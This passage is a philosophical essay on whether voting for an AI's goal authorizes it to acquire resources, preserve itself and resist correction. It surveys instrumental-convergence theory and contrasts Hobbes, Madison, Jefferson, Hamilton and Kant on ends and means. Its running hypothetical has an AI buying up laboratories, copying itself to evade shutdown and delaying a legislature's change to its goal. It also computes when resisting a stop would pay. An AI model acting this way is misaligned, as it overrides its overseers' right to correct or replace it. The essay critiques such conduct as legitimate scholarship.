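# Does approving an AI's goal authorize it to gain resources, preserve itself and resist correction?

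## Voting on an AI's goal and leaving the means to the system

Political theorists have long discussed a division of labor in which citizens choose what a government should achieve and experts choose how. Some writers extend the idea to artificial intelligence, with people keeping control of the goals and a powerful AI system working out the means. The idea is appealing because most voters know what they care about, but few have the technical knowledge, such as pharmacology, needed to achieve it. However, a vote on a goal settles very little about which means the system may use, and the public might hesitate to allow anyone some of the most useful means, such as gaining control of more resources.

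Suppose the public votes that an AI shall "reduce human disease as far as possible". The system can plan, spend money and direct research without a person approving each step. Infections fall, and two cancers become treatable. The system also buys laboratories, a few at first and later most of those for sale. It keeps itself running by copying itself to a second data center before engineers can switch off the first. When the legislature drafts a narrower goal, limited to infectious disease, the system delays the change because there would be more cancer under the new goal. Each of these actions plausibly reduces disease, but the ballot mentioned none of them.

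The system's final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is less disease. The words "as far as possible" make this goal open-ended, because the system can never fully achieve it and more effort or resources could always advance it. An order to vaccinate every child in one province against measles by June would not be open-ended, because another laboratory would add little once every child had been vaccinated.

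Buying laboratories, staying in operation and delaying a new goal are examples of the three convergent subgoals at issue: acquiring resources, self-preservation and resisting correction. Convergent subgoals are means that help with almost any final goal. The theory of instrumental convergence holds that a system with the task of building railways would have much the same uses for money, continued operation and a goal that nobody can change. Correction is any act by which people with the right to do so stop, change or replace an AI system or its goal. A system therefore resists correction if it locks out the legislature, but not if it locks out a thief with a stolen password.

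When the public votes for a goal, it ratifies that goal, which means approving it through a recognized collective procedure. The vote creates a mandate, which consists of the authority the public gives by a collective decision and the limits of that authority. If the ballot names only the goal, those limits are hard to determine.

### Algocracy and the complaint about opacity

Much of the philosophical writing on rule by algorithms starts from a different worry, that people cannot understand the decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which computer algorithms collect and organize the data behind decisions, and so structure and constrain what people in the system can do. Aneesh had earlier used the word in work on labor migration to distinguish such systems from markets, where prices constrain people, and from bureaucracies, where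 laws and regulations do. Danaher intends the term itself to be neutral, and he does not mean machines seizing a government. A tax agency that used software to pick people to audit would count, whether officers requested each selection, could only override it, or had no part in it.

Legitimacy is what a public decision procedure needs to exercise authority over people rightfully. Danaher holds that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. He argues that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for both, so it threatens legitimacy, however good the results. His argument adapts one by the philosopher David Estlund against epistocracy, rule by those who know best. Estlund argues that better knowledge of the right outcome does not excuse a ruler from giving people reasons they can follow.

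Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. Software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers need the software to plot a route to them. Everyone can understand that the purpose is efficiency, but no single person can follow how the system works. Danaher argues that in public life, knowing the purpose is not enough. When software looks for tax evaders, for instance, respect for citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to scrutinize, in at least moderate detail, the factors that make it succeed. If that is right, it counts against any scheme in which the public knows an AI's goal and little else.

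Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only because opaque government violates the public's rights and obligations owed to the public. Volkov also doubts that these norms bind algorithmic decision-makers as they bind human officials. If they don't, the objection to opacity needs a new foundation. The first point is the useful one for the disease system, because it shifts attention from whether people could follow the reasoning behind a purchase to whether the purchase wronged anyone or violated a right.

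Opacity and lack of authorization are separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other. The reasoning behind these acts is easy to follow. For example, a system with the goal of reducing disease would have an obvious reason to acquire more laboratories, and it could publish a clear memo on every purchase. Even complete transparency would not settle whether anyone had given it the right to buy them.

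### Choosing the goal in place of following the reasons

People who cannot follow an AI system's reasoning may still be able to choose its goals. Sætra, in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that government by AI might, in theory, offer better participation and legitimacy as well as more efficiency, provided that humans control the direction and fundamental goals of society. König and Wenzelburger (2021), in *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism*, are much warier of algorithms in politics but draw a similar line. They argue that algorithms may help select policy instruments for goals that people have already set, but see danger once algorithms help set the goals.

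The proposal moves participation and comprehension to an earlier stage. Voters can understand the sentence on the ballot, argue that housing should come first, and vote, all without understanding a drug's biochemistry. The system's later decisions then draw their legitimacy from that vote. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) suggests that where nobody can explain each decision, the public should at least have stable principles that state what the system is trying to do and what it will not do, along with a way to contest outcomes. A goal on a ballot states what the system is trying to do, but not what it will refrain from doing.

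The most developed theory of this division of labor comes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano, who applied it to human experts and legislators. *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State* (Christiano 2015) argues that citizens are in charge if they determine society's aims and everyone else faithfully pursues them. Citizens can choose the aims because there is no publicly accepted expertise about them, whereas learning about the means takes more time than people with jobs and families have. The aims must be reasonably specific, and citizens must also decide the trade-offs between them and the constraints on how society pursues them. *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (Christiano 2019) includes procedural values, such as rights, among the things citizens choose. The disease ballot sets no trade-offs against cost, privacy or self-government, and no constraints. Anyone who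 cited Christiano to defend the system's three acts would therefore be leaving out the trade-offs and constraints that the theory requires.

Voters do not usually write the aims they vote on. *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (Ivanković, 2015) summarizes a version of Christiano's theory in which citizens mostly choose between packages of aims prepared by politicians and civil society groups. Whoever drafts the packages therefore has a large say in whether any constraint on the means reaches the ballot.

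Even a better ballot would leave voters unable to see most of the means. *Values-Only Voting?* (2017), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post that draws on the philosopher Jason Brennan's book *Against Democracy*, compares voters to a yacht owner who names the port and leaves the sailing to a captain. The owner can at least tell whether the boat has reached Bermuda or Haiti, but voters lack even that check. Suppose they elect a Full Employment Party whose sole goal is to reduce unemployment as much as possible, and four years later unemployment has doubled. The party may still have done the best anyone could in terrible conditions. To judge that, voters would need the social science that the division of labor was meant to spare them. The disease mandate has the same problem, because "as far as possible" sets no fixed target to measure results against.

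Christiano has conceded part of this. A critic, Prijić-Samaržija, persuaded him that citizens need reasonable confidence that the system is pursuing their aims, and he now calls the model incomplete without that confidence. His remedy relies on overlapping knowledge and competition. Economists can explain their work to policy analysts, who can explain it to politicians and journalists, who can explain it to everyone else. Rivals along this chain have an incentive to point out serious deficiencies in the expertise behind a policy.

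This is a sensible answer to the problem of unfaithful or incompetent agents, but the disease system buys laboratories and keeps itself running because it pursues its aim faithfully and well. Auditors would find its results excellent. Only the delay might raise an alarm, because the old goal is no longer the public's once the legislature has adopted a new one, and even then somebody has to notice. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that delegation to bodies such as central banks works because their principals can monitor them, assess their performance and revoke their powers. If an AI understood its overseers far better than they understood it, that arrangement could be reversed. Rost is discussing a superintelligent governor, and overseers would be better placed with a less capable research system.

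### Wanting, foreseeing, tolerating and authorizing

Even if voters did see some or all of the means, their attitude toward them would still matter. A person can take at least four attitudes to a means, and an argument for a broad mandate can start with one and end with another without anyone noticing.

- To want a means is to favor it. A voter hopes that the system will take over the closed laboratory in her town.
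- To foresee a means is to expect it, gladly or not. An engineer votes yes while expecting the system to keep a spare copy of itself.
- To tolerate a means is to know of it and let it pass. A father dislikes the buying of laboratories but does not protest, because his son's medicine comes from one of them.
- To authorize a means is to give the system the right to use it in one's name. The public votes that the system may buy laboratories up to a fixed sum each year.

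Wanting, foreseeing, tolerating and authorizing something are different. Shareholders may authorize a board to mortgage the headquarters while hoping it never does, and the engineer above may dread the spare copy she foresees. Wanting and foreseeing are states of mind, and tolerating something mostly means not acting against it. Authorizing is an act that changes what the system has a right to do and makes the public partly answerable for the result. No single voter can authorize the system on everyone else's behalf, however strongly she wants the laboratories.

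Voters may not even foresee the means. Christiano cites surveys in which between 30 and 60 percent of answers to basic political questions are wrong, though he denies that this stops people from promoting their interests. It is a short inference from a goal like "reduce disease" to a means like "delay any change of goal", but few voters will have had reason to make it.

Tolerance is probably the attitude most easily mistaken for authority, because an observer sees no protest in either case. In *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, Mei and Broyde (2025) argue that the legal scholar Anu Bradford makes this mistake when she treats companies' worldwide adoption of European technology rules as a validation of Europe's regulatory agenda. They reply that Meta, which rebuilt its data practices to fit those rules, earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has incurred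 more than €2.5 billion in fines under the privacy regulation, so it complied because refusal was expensive. A public that depends on the disease system for its medicines is in a similar position, and its silence becomes weaker evidence of the system's authority as the system acquires more laboratories.

Gratitude is no better as evidence of authorization. Abiri observes that social media gave people far wider means to speak and organize, yet many of them kept asking why a handful of firms should set the rules. The platforms' usefulness did not amount to authorization. Abiri defines legitimacy sociologically, as a widespread belief among those subject to power that its exercise is rightful, and that belief can also exist without authorization. A grateful public might come to see the disease system as the proper owner of every laboratory in the country without ever having decided that it should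 own them.

The system could try to work out what people want and act on that. Researchers already use language models to predict how individuals would rate policy statements and to draft statements that a group might share. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) support using such tools to guide a public's own deliberation but warn against using them to make binding decisions. They argue that a collective will has no definite content apart from the procedures that represent it. An accurate forecast that 70 percent of voters would like more laboratories would be good evidence of what voters want, but it would not authorize the system to act.

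Did the vote to reduce disease also give the system a right to the laboratories, the second copy and the delay? Thomas Hobbes expressed the old idea that a right to an end includes a right to the means, which favors yes. If the answer is no, whoever drafts the ballot also has to ask whether the mandate must say so. The mandate could contain an explicit denial, which forbids a named means, or an implied limit might already bind the system without being stated.

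The answer may differ depending on whether an AI is gaining resources, preserving itself or resisting correction. König and Wenzelburger count the ability to revise earlier decisions among the guarantees of democracy, and they describe democratic politics as a process of finding out what the goals should be, which no single vote completes. An AI that delays a change to its goal interferes with that process immediately, whereas one that buys a laboratory does not, at least until its purchases become very large.

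## How widely goals favor the same subgoals

If the theory of instrumental convergence is right, whoever drafts a ballot on an AI's final goal can predict, before knowing which goal will win, that the AI will have subgoals of gaining resources, preserving itself and resisting correction. There is strong support for the claim that these subgoals are useful, but much weaker support for claims about what AI systems will do.

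Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that having a harmless goal does not ensure that an AI system will be harmless. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to acquire resources, protect themselves, and prevent changes to their utility functions (the numerical scales on which they rank outcomes), though he allowed that exceptional systems would want to modify theirs. Designers may be able to remove such drives, but they would have to do so deliberately.

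The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain subgoals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people do things that serve many of their goals, such as filing a tax return, without feeling an urge to do them.

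Bostrom argues that an agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it doesn't value its own survival. It is also more likely to work toward its present goal later if it still has that goal, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to the goal now. For software that can copy itself, Bostrom thinks keeping the goal matters more than keeping any particular machine running. Resources are useful because, with good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose. But he adds that an agent that can't acquire resources easily, or that has rivals of similar strength, may lose more than it gains by expanding, and that an agent might change its own goal to make itself a more trustworthy partner.

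This reasoning applies equally to a thief who tampers with the disease system's goal and a legislature that lawfully replaces it, because either change would mean less work toward the present goal. An AI would need some further reason to resist the thief but give way to the legislature.

### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Bostrom's argument is informal, and skeptics suspected that people who worried about power-seeking machines were projecting human instincts onto them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) responded with theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible.

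Here is a simplified version of their main example:

```
                        START
         _________________|_________________
        |                 |                 |
    shut down          go left          go right
        |                 |                 |
       OFF             Room L       Room R1 <-> Room R2
  (stay forever)   (stay forever)     (stay in either)
```

The agent leaves START once and cannot return. Suppose that only the reward where it finally settles counts, and that it can settle in OFF, L, R1 or R2. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among these four places. OFF gets the highest reward in six of them, L in six, and one of the two right-hand rooms in twelve. An optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, and goes right twice as often as it goes left. This result doesn't assume that the agent values being switched on.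 The agent usually avoids shutdown because OFF is only one of the four places where it can settle.

The general proof relies on swapping rewards. If a reward function makes going left best, exchanging the rewards of L and R1 makes going right best. Every reward function that favors the left therefore has a partner that favors the right, but some that favor the right have no partner that favors the left. Turner and colleagues are counting rearrangements of this kind when they say "most" reward functions. They define power as the agent's average ability to achieve many possible goals from a given position. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has power 1/2, and an agent with a free choice between two places to stay has power 2/3.

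The result also applies to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost on the left is about to catch the player, most reward functions favor going right, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring. This is because a player who survives can still reach thousands of different long-run patterns of play, while death leaves only the final screen.

The theorem about shutdown covers agents that maximize average reward over the long run in a finite environment, but real systems rarely act optimally or see the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the analysis to other ways of making decisions, including choosing at random and learning from experience. The 2021 theorems apply most directly to one of the disease system's three acts, staying in operation. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.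 Their model does not cover the delay, because nobody in it can change the agent's reward function.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued without limit

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that Bostrom's formulation combines two claims that need separate arguments, and that predictions of catastrophe require a third claim.

- A subgoal would help. More laboratories would raise the chance that disease falls.
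- An agent would pursue the subgoal. The system would actually try to buy the laboratories, given the costs, the risks and whatever else it values.
- An agent would pursue the subgoal without limit. In Thorstad's version, the agent would seek so much that success would permanently disempower humanity.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent is likely to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money too, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The disease ballot specifies only one goal, so any values like these would have to come from somewhere else, such as the system's training.

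### The value of preventing a stop

A numerical example makes the difference between usefulness and pursuit easier to see. Let success for the disease system mean that deaths from infection fall by half within ten years, and suppose there is a 10% chance that its operators stop it early. If it continues, it succeeds with probability 0.70. If they stop it, human researchers can still build on its work, and the probability is 0.20. Its overall chance of success is

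0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65.

If the system could prevent the stop with no downside, its chance of success would rise by 0.05 to 0.70. That gain is the probability of a stop, 0.1, multiplied by how much a stop would reduce the chance of success, 0.50.

The same system might instead be given a railway to build, with a 0.50 probability of success if it continues and 0.10 if the operators stop it. Its overall probability of success is 0.46, which rises to 0.50 if it prevents the stop. Railways and infections have little in common, but preventing the stop helps with both, as it would with any goal that the system is more likely to achieve by continuing.

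Whether the system would try is less clear, because an attempt can fail. Suppose the operators shut the system down whenever an attempt fails. If the attempt works with probability *x*, the disease system succeeds with probability 0.70*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*), which is more than the 0.65 it would have without resisting only if *x* is above 0.90. The threshold for the railway system is also 0.90. Since the operators would have left the system alone nine times out of ten anyway, only a very reliable method of resistance is worth the risk. Both systems could therefore benefit from preventing the stop and still have good reason not to try.

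In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith (2024) sets out the factors that would affect an AI's decision whether to attempt a takeover, including how satisfied it would be with its best harmless plan, how likely the attempt is to succeed, how bad a failed attempt would be, and how much it objects to the steps required. He argues that the classic case for alarm depends heavily on the AI being able to take over the world very easily. When taking over is hard, the trade-offs become much more complicated.

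Some goals, once achieved, give a system no reason to prevent its operators from stopping it. If a system ordered to vaccinate every child in one province against measles has vaccinated them all, its chance of success is 1 whether or not the operators stop it, so it gains nothing by preventing them. A goal can also be too urgent for these subgoals to help. Gallow imagines an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Pausing to hoard resources would delay the delivery.

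Bostrom replies that an agent could keep acquiring resources after finishing its task. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could use the extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32 good ones, as long as doing so had no relevant drawback. If the vaccination system put its probability of having reached every child at 0.999, another round of checks could add at most 0.001, and almost any drawback would outweigh that. Carlsmith finds the silliness of a similar example in Bostrom's later work instructive because it shows how little Bostrom imagines an agent must give up to gain power. Someone who wanted a single paperclip and a week with their family would probably stay home and accept being slightly less sure about the paperclip.

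The sign can change when the goal itself includes accepting correction. Suppose the disease system's score is its chance of success, minus 0.10 if it prevents a stop. Preventing a stop now scores 0.60, while leaving it possible scores 0.65. But the result depends on whether the penalty is large enough. If the chance of a stop rose from 10% to 60%, leaving it possible would score only 0.40, and preventing it would again score higher. With a fixed penalty, the system would let operators keep the ability to stop it only when they were unlikely to use it.

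| Case | Stop left in place | Stop prevented | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, 10% chance of a stop | 0.65 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| Railway, 10% chance of a stop | 0.46 | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| Finished vaccination task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Disease, penalty of 0.10, 10% chance of a stop | 0.65 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Disease, penalty of 0.10, 60% chance of a stop | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

### Goals chosen at random

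If nearly all goals favor the same subgoals, a randomly chosen goal should usually favor them too. Gallow tests this with an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires he draws at random. He gives each possible outcome a number for how well it would satisfy her, using a method that favors no outcome in advance. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. This includes a choice between survival and destruction, since random desires might favor a world without her.

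Some biases do appear when Sia has more options or makes several decisions in a row. Under further assumptions about how Gallow draws her desires, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She also tends to keep her desires, and *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft, explains why. Suppose Sia cares only about which of two prizes she gets. She can either keep her desires and choose between the prizes later, or change her desires so that she will later choose the second prize. If she now prefers the first prize, she does better by keeping her desires. If she now prefers the second, she gets it either way, so keeping her desires is never worse.

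She also leans toward acts that give her more choices later. Suppose a game offers one prize a day for ten days and ends when she takes one. She has ten possible plans, and nine of them begin with waiting, so an agent that picks a plan and sticks to it will probably wait on the first day. Gallow finds no similar bias toward survival or resources, although in particular decisions surviving or gaining resources may also give her more choices.

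Of the disease system's three acts, the delay has the most support in Gallow's analysis, and it also interferes most directly with a later vote. This is awkward for a public that wants to be able to change its mind. But the disease system's goal isn't drawn at random. Voters can read it on the ballot, and anyone can see that laboratories help with medical research. Gallow's doubts are more of a problem for a drafter who tries to predict the means without knowing the goal.

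Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it neglects the means to a goal it has, and an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it. They may well be right that dropping a goal is not a mistake in reasoning. But Bostrom's point about usefulness still stands, because the disease system would decide whether to delay the legislature while it still had the old goal, and delay would serve that goal.

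### When one position is more powerful than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to defend what is right in the thesis against Gallow's and Thorstad's criticisms. He treats a position as a set of available gambles, each of which assigns a probability to every final outcome. One position is clearly more powerful than another if it offers all the other's gambles and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated preferences over the outcomes is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra gambles extend the set in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position.

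Survival roughly fits this description. A surviving agent can still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival adds options without removing any. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power fit less well, because supposing that they help with every possible end requires some idealization. Tarsney and Gallow disagree largely because they make different assumptions about what the agent may care about. Gallow's agent, Sia, might object to survival itself, whereas Tarsney's agent cares about survival only for what it can then bring about.

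Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such choices and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. On the other path, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first path, where it is certain to be satisfied, since the second gives it only a 5/6 chance. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the second path, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. The disease system might face a similar choice between a large budget with close supervision and a small budget without it, and the public could not predict its choice from convergence alone.

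The thesis predicts more about an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent wants, such power would be better than almost any alternative, unless gaining it would require giving up a great deal or the agent is already well placed. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict much less in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. He also grants that an agent might simply be averse to seeking power. Someone who doesn't know the agent's preferences has no reason to think aversion more likely than attraction, but designers who choose those preferences know more about them.

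### From open options to disempowered people

Thorstad's main objection is that keeping options open is not the same as taking power away from people. Turner and colleagues define an agent as gaining power when it becomes better able to achieve its goals, whether those are to benefit humanity or to drink green tea. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

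He also doubts that we can learn much about danger by counting reward functions. He imagines replacing the single OFF state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland adds nine places to settle to the diagram above, one of those nine gets the highest reward in three quarters of the arrangements, so most optimal agents would go to Dreamland. If that prediction is sound, adding a Dreamland is an easy fix for engineers. If instead a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of states is a poor guide to its behavior.

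We also learn little about a particular agent by rearranging its rewards. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Training, like upbringing, makes some goals much more likely than others. Experiments are needed to determine how well it does this for current AI agents. Turner and colleagues themselves say that designers usually try to specify good rewards.

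These objections seriously weaken the claim that AI systems will pursue power without limit, but they do less to reassure the public about smaller acts. Tarsney points out that one party's power need not reduce another's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would give way to any of the others, each can get any topping. When people want different things and will not give way, one party's power does partly reduce another's. The disease system may buy a laboratory and still leave plenty for everyone else, at least early on. But the system and the legislature cannot both control the system's goal, since the legislature cannot change it while the system is successfully preventing the change.

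### What an argument about the mandate can use

The ballot's wording is enough to show that the voters were silent about these means. Their silence matters because a careful drafter could have foreseen that laboratories, continued operation and an unchanging goal would help. This argument depends very little on the convergence thesis. A gain of 0.05 is enough to make the means useful in this sense, and the argument holds whether every AI would pursue them or only a few.

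To argue that the public must have approved the means because the goal was impossible without them, one would have to rule out every other way of reaching the goal. The theorems only show which course is best, and the second-best course may also reach the goal. In the worked example, a disease system that leaves the stop in place still succeeds with probability 0.65, so preventing the stop is useful but not necessary.

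The words "as far as possible" make it easy to confuse a useful means with a necessary one. If only the highest attainable chance of success fulfills the mandate, then a chance of 0.65 falls short when 0.70 is attainable, and every means that raises the chance becomes necessary. That conclusion comes from reading the ballot literally, and it would apply even to a means that helped with no other goal. The fact that many goals favor the same means does not show that voters who approved those words also approved everything the maximum requires.

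## The argument that approving an end approves its means

Someone who wanted to defend the disease system's purchases could put the case in four lines:

1. The public approved the goal of reducing disease as far as possible.
2. Buying laboratories serves that goal.
3. Whoever approves an end approves whatever serves it.
4. So the public approved buying laboratories.

The same argument can be made for the second copy and the delay. Lines 1 and 2 are easy to accept, since the public did vote for the goal and more laboratories would help. Line 3, the transfer premise, extends approval from an end to its means. It seems most plausible if "approve" means "favor", since anyone who favors less disease has some reason to favor what brings it about. But favoring a means does not give anyone a right to use it, so a defender of the argument needs a version of the premise in which authority also transfers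 from an end to its means.

### Hobbes and Madison on ends and means

Thomas Hobbes defends the premise in *Leviathan* (1651). He argues that people can live in peace only if they agree with one another to set up a sovereign, a man or an assembly with power over them all. In chapter 18, he says that the purpose of this agreement is peace and defense, and that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". Hobbes concludes that the sovereign may judge what peace requires and do whatever he thinks necessary. From this he derives the sovereign's rights to censor books, make the rules of property, decide lawsuits, wage war, raise taxes and choose every minister.

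Hobbes also held that subjects own everything the sovereign does as if they had done it themselves, so a subject who complains of the sovereign's injustice is complaining about himself. If voters had this relation to the disease system, a rival researcher who objected to its monopoly on laboratories would be objecting to her own act.

But authorship depends on how much authority people gave their representative. In the chapter *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, Hobbes defines authority as a right to act by commission or license from the person whose right it is. People own only the acts they commissioned, which includes everything their representative does if they gave him authority "without stint". Hobbes's subjects gave the sovereign almost unlimited authority at the start, so they had already authorized his means, and the maxim about ends and means adds little.

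A ballot that names one goal looks much more like a limited commission. The words "as far as possible" describe how much disease the system should remove and leave open what it may do along the way, so they don't support a defender's reply that the phrase amounts to "without stint". Hobbes also had a special reason to leave the sovereign's judgment unchecked, because he thought that people without a final judge would go back to war. A public that withholds a power from its disease system risks slower medical progress, which is serious but less so than civil war.

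James Madison defended a more modest principle in *Federalist*, no. 44 (1788). Critics had objected to the clause in the proposed United States Constitution that lets Congress make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its listed powers. Madison replied that Congress would have had the power to make such laws even without the clause. He wrote that no axiom is clearer than that "wherever the end is required, the means are authorised".

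This axiom fits the disease ballot well, because the ballot requires the end by saying that the AI "shall" reduce disease. The public could not reasonably give this order and then object that nobody had mentioned computers. But Madison then restated the axiom to say that a general power to do a thing includes every particular power *necessary* for doing it. Whether the axiom covers the system's three acts therefore depends on what counts as necessary.

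### Indispensable means and useful ones

Three years later, the American government was divided over that word. Congress had passed a bill to create a national bank, but the Constitution did not mention a power to create corporations, so President Washington asked his cabinet whether he could lawfully sign the bill.

Thomas Jefferson, in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of the Bill for Establishing a National Bank* (1791), answered that a means is necessary only if the power granted would be worthless without it. He wrote that a bank might be convenient for collecting taxes, but that treasury orders and the existing banks could do the same work. He added that a bank whose notes circulated all over the world would be even more convenient, but that this did not mean anyone had the power to establish one.

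Alexander Hamilton, in his *Opinion on the Constitutionality of an Act to Establish a Bank* (1791), replied that in ordinary speech "necessary" often means only useful or conducive to. He pointed out that Congress had already provided for lighthouses under its power to regulate trade, though it could have regulated trade without them. He argued that few measures of any government would pass Jefferson's test, and that the test would make a national bank unlawful while state banks existed but lawful if they closed. Hamilton concluded that the degree to which a measure is necessary is a matter of opinion and affects whether it is wise, not whether it is lawful. Washington sided with Hamilton and signed the bill.

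Under Jefferson's test, the disease system may use computers and research supplies, since its mandate would be worthless without them. It may not buy a laboratory if it could rent one. It also may not prevent its operators from stopping it, since that would be useful but not indispensable. Buying laboratories would easily pass Hamilton's test.

Hamilton read implied powers generously, but even he did not rely on the transfer premise alone. Under his test, a measure must have an obvious relation to an end within the government's powers, and it must not be forbidden by the constitution, immoral, or contrary to the essential ends of political society. He added that a measure has a strong presumption in its favor if it does not abridge an existing right of any state or individual. If the legislature could lawfully change the system's goal before the vote, the delay interferes with an existing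 right and loses that presumption.

He was probably right that strict necessity is unworkable as a daily rule. A research system that had to prove each microscope indispensable would get little done. His complaint that necessity changes with circumstances applies less to an ordinary mandate than to a constitution, because the public can revise a mandate when circumstances change.

Either test also needs someone to apply it. Hobbes gave that job to the sovereign. Jefferson thought this would end limited government, because if Congress could do anything good for the country and were the sole judge of what was good, it could also do whatever evil it pleased. If Congress misread its powers, Madison expected the executive and the courts to check it and, as a last resort, voters to elect more faithful representatives.

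The disease system may well know better than anyone which means matter, but it would be judging the extent of its own powers. If its judgment were final, limiting it to indispensable means would do little, because it could make almost any means indispensable by choosing a more ambitious target. Madison's remedy suits the problem better, but it works only while people can still replace whoever misuses the power. An AI that delays a change to its goal makes that remedy less effective against its own mistakes.

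### Willing an end and deputizing someone else

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) states the best-known philosophical principle about ends and means, that whoever wills an end also wills the means that are indispensable to it and within his power, so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions. Suppose a woman is determined to be in Vienna tomorrow morning, knows that the night train is the only way to get there, and refuses to board it. Her refusal is inconsistent with her aim, and she can resolve the inconsistency either by boarding the train or by giving up the trip.

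Kant's principle covers only indispensable means, so it does not support a transfer premise about useful ones. Under Kant's principle, the woman can also give up her end instead of accepting the means, an option the transfer premise does not offer. Voters who learned that reducing disease "as far as possible" required permanent control of every laboratory could reasonably decide that they wanted something less. Under the transfer premise, their vote would already have granted that control.

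Willing a means is also different from authorizing another agent to use it. Suppose a patient wants to recover and surgery is the only way. If she is consistent, she will agree to the operation. But a surgeon still needs her consent before operating, and she has not given it merely because refusing would be inconsistent. Similarly, an inconsistency in what the public wants would be a good reason to ask the public again, but it would not entitle the system to answer on the public's behalf.

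Voters can collectively approve a goal and reject every means to it, even if each voter is consistent. Suppose the system can reduce disease further only by either buying the private laboratories or opening everyone's medical records. A third of voters want the goal and would accept the purchases but not the open records. Another third want the goal and would accept open records but not the purchases. The rest reject the goal and both means. The goal wins by two to one and each means loses by two to one, though no voter has violated Kant's principle.

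*Instrumental Rationality*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates two questions that are easy to confuse here: whether a person's attitudes cohere, as the traveler's do not, and whether reasons for an end become reasons for the means. Korsgaard, in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues from a Kantian position that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt those ends. Coherence among the voters' attitudes is therefore a weak basis for a claim about the system's rights.

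The defender could instead argue that voters intended more than the ballot mentioned. In "The Structure of Intention" (1970), the philosopher Roderick Chisholm proposed that intention is diffusive. If a rational person acts to bring about one thing, and believes that doing so will also bring about another, then she intends the two together. On this view, the engineer who votes yes while expecting the system to keep a spare copy of itself intends both less disease and a spare copy, together. Chisholm did not infer that she intends the spare copy by itself. His principle also depends on what she believes, so it does not apply to the many voters who never thought about spare copies.

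Michael Bratman rejected the principle in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He imagined one bomber who attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the children in a neighboring school will die, and another who kills the same children to terrorize the enemy. The second bomber has to work out how to kill them and avoid troop movements that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school. The first bomber doesn't need to do either, even though he considered the deaths before deciding. Bratman concluded that a person can knowingly choose a whole package without intending every part of it.

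The engineer seems to be in a similar position. If the copying failed, she would do nothing to fix it and might be relieved. Bratman accepted that someone who intends an end must also intend the means she believes necessary, so his argument is consistent with something like Kant's principle. But the dispute matters less to the mandate than it first appears, because even if Chisholm were right and every voter intended the package, the public would still have to do something to turn those intentions into a grant of authority.

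### Do reasons and permissions pass to the means?

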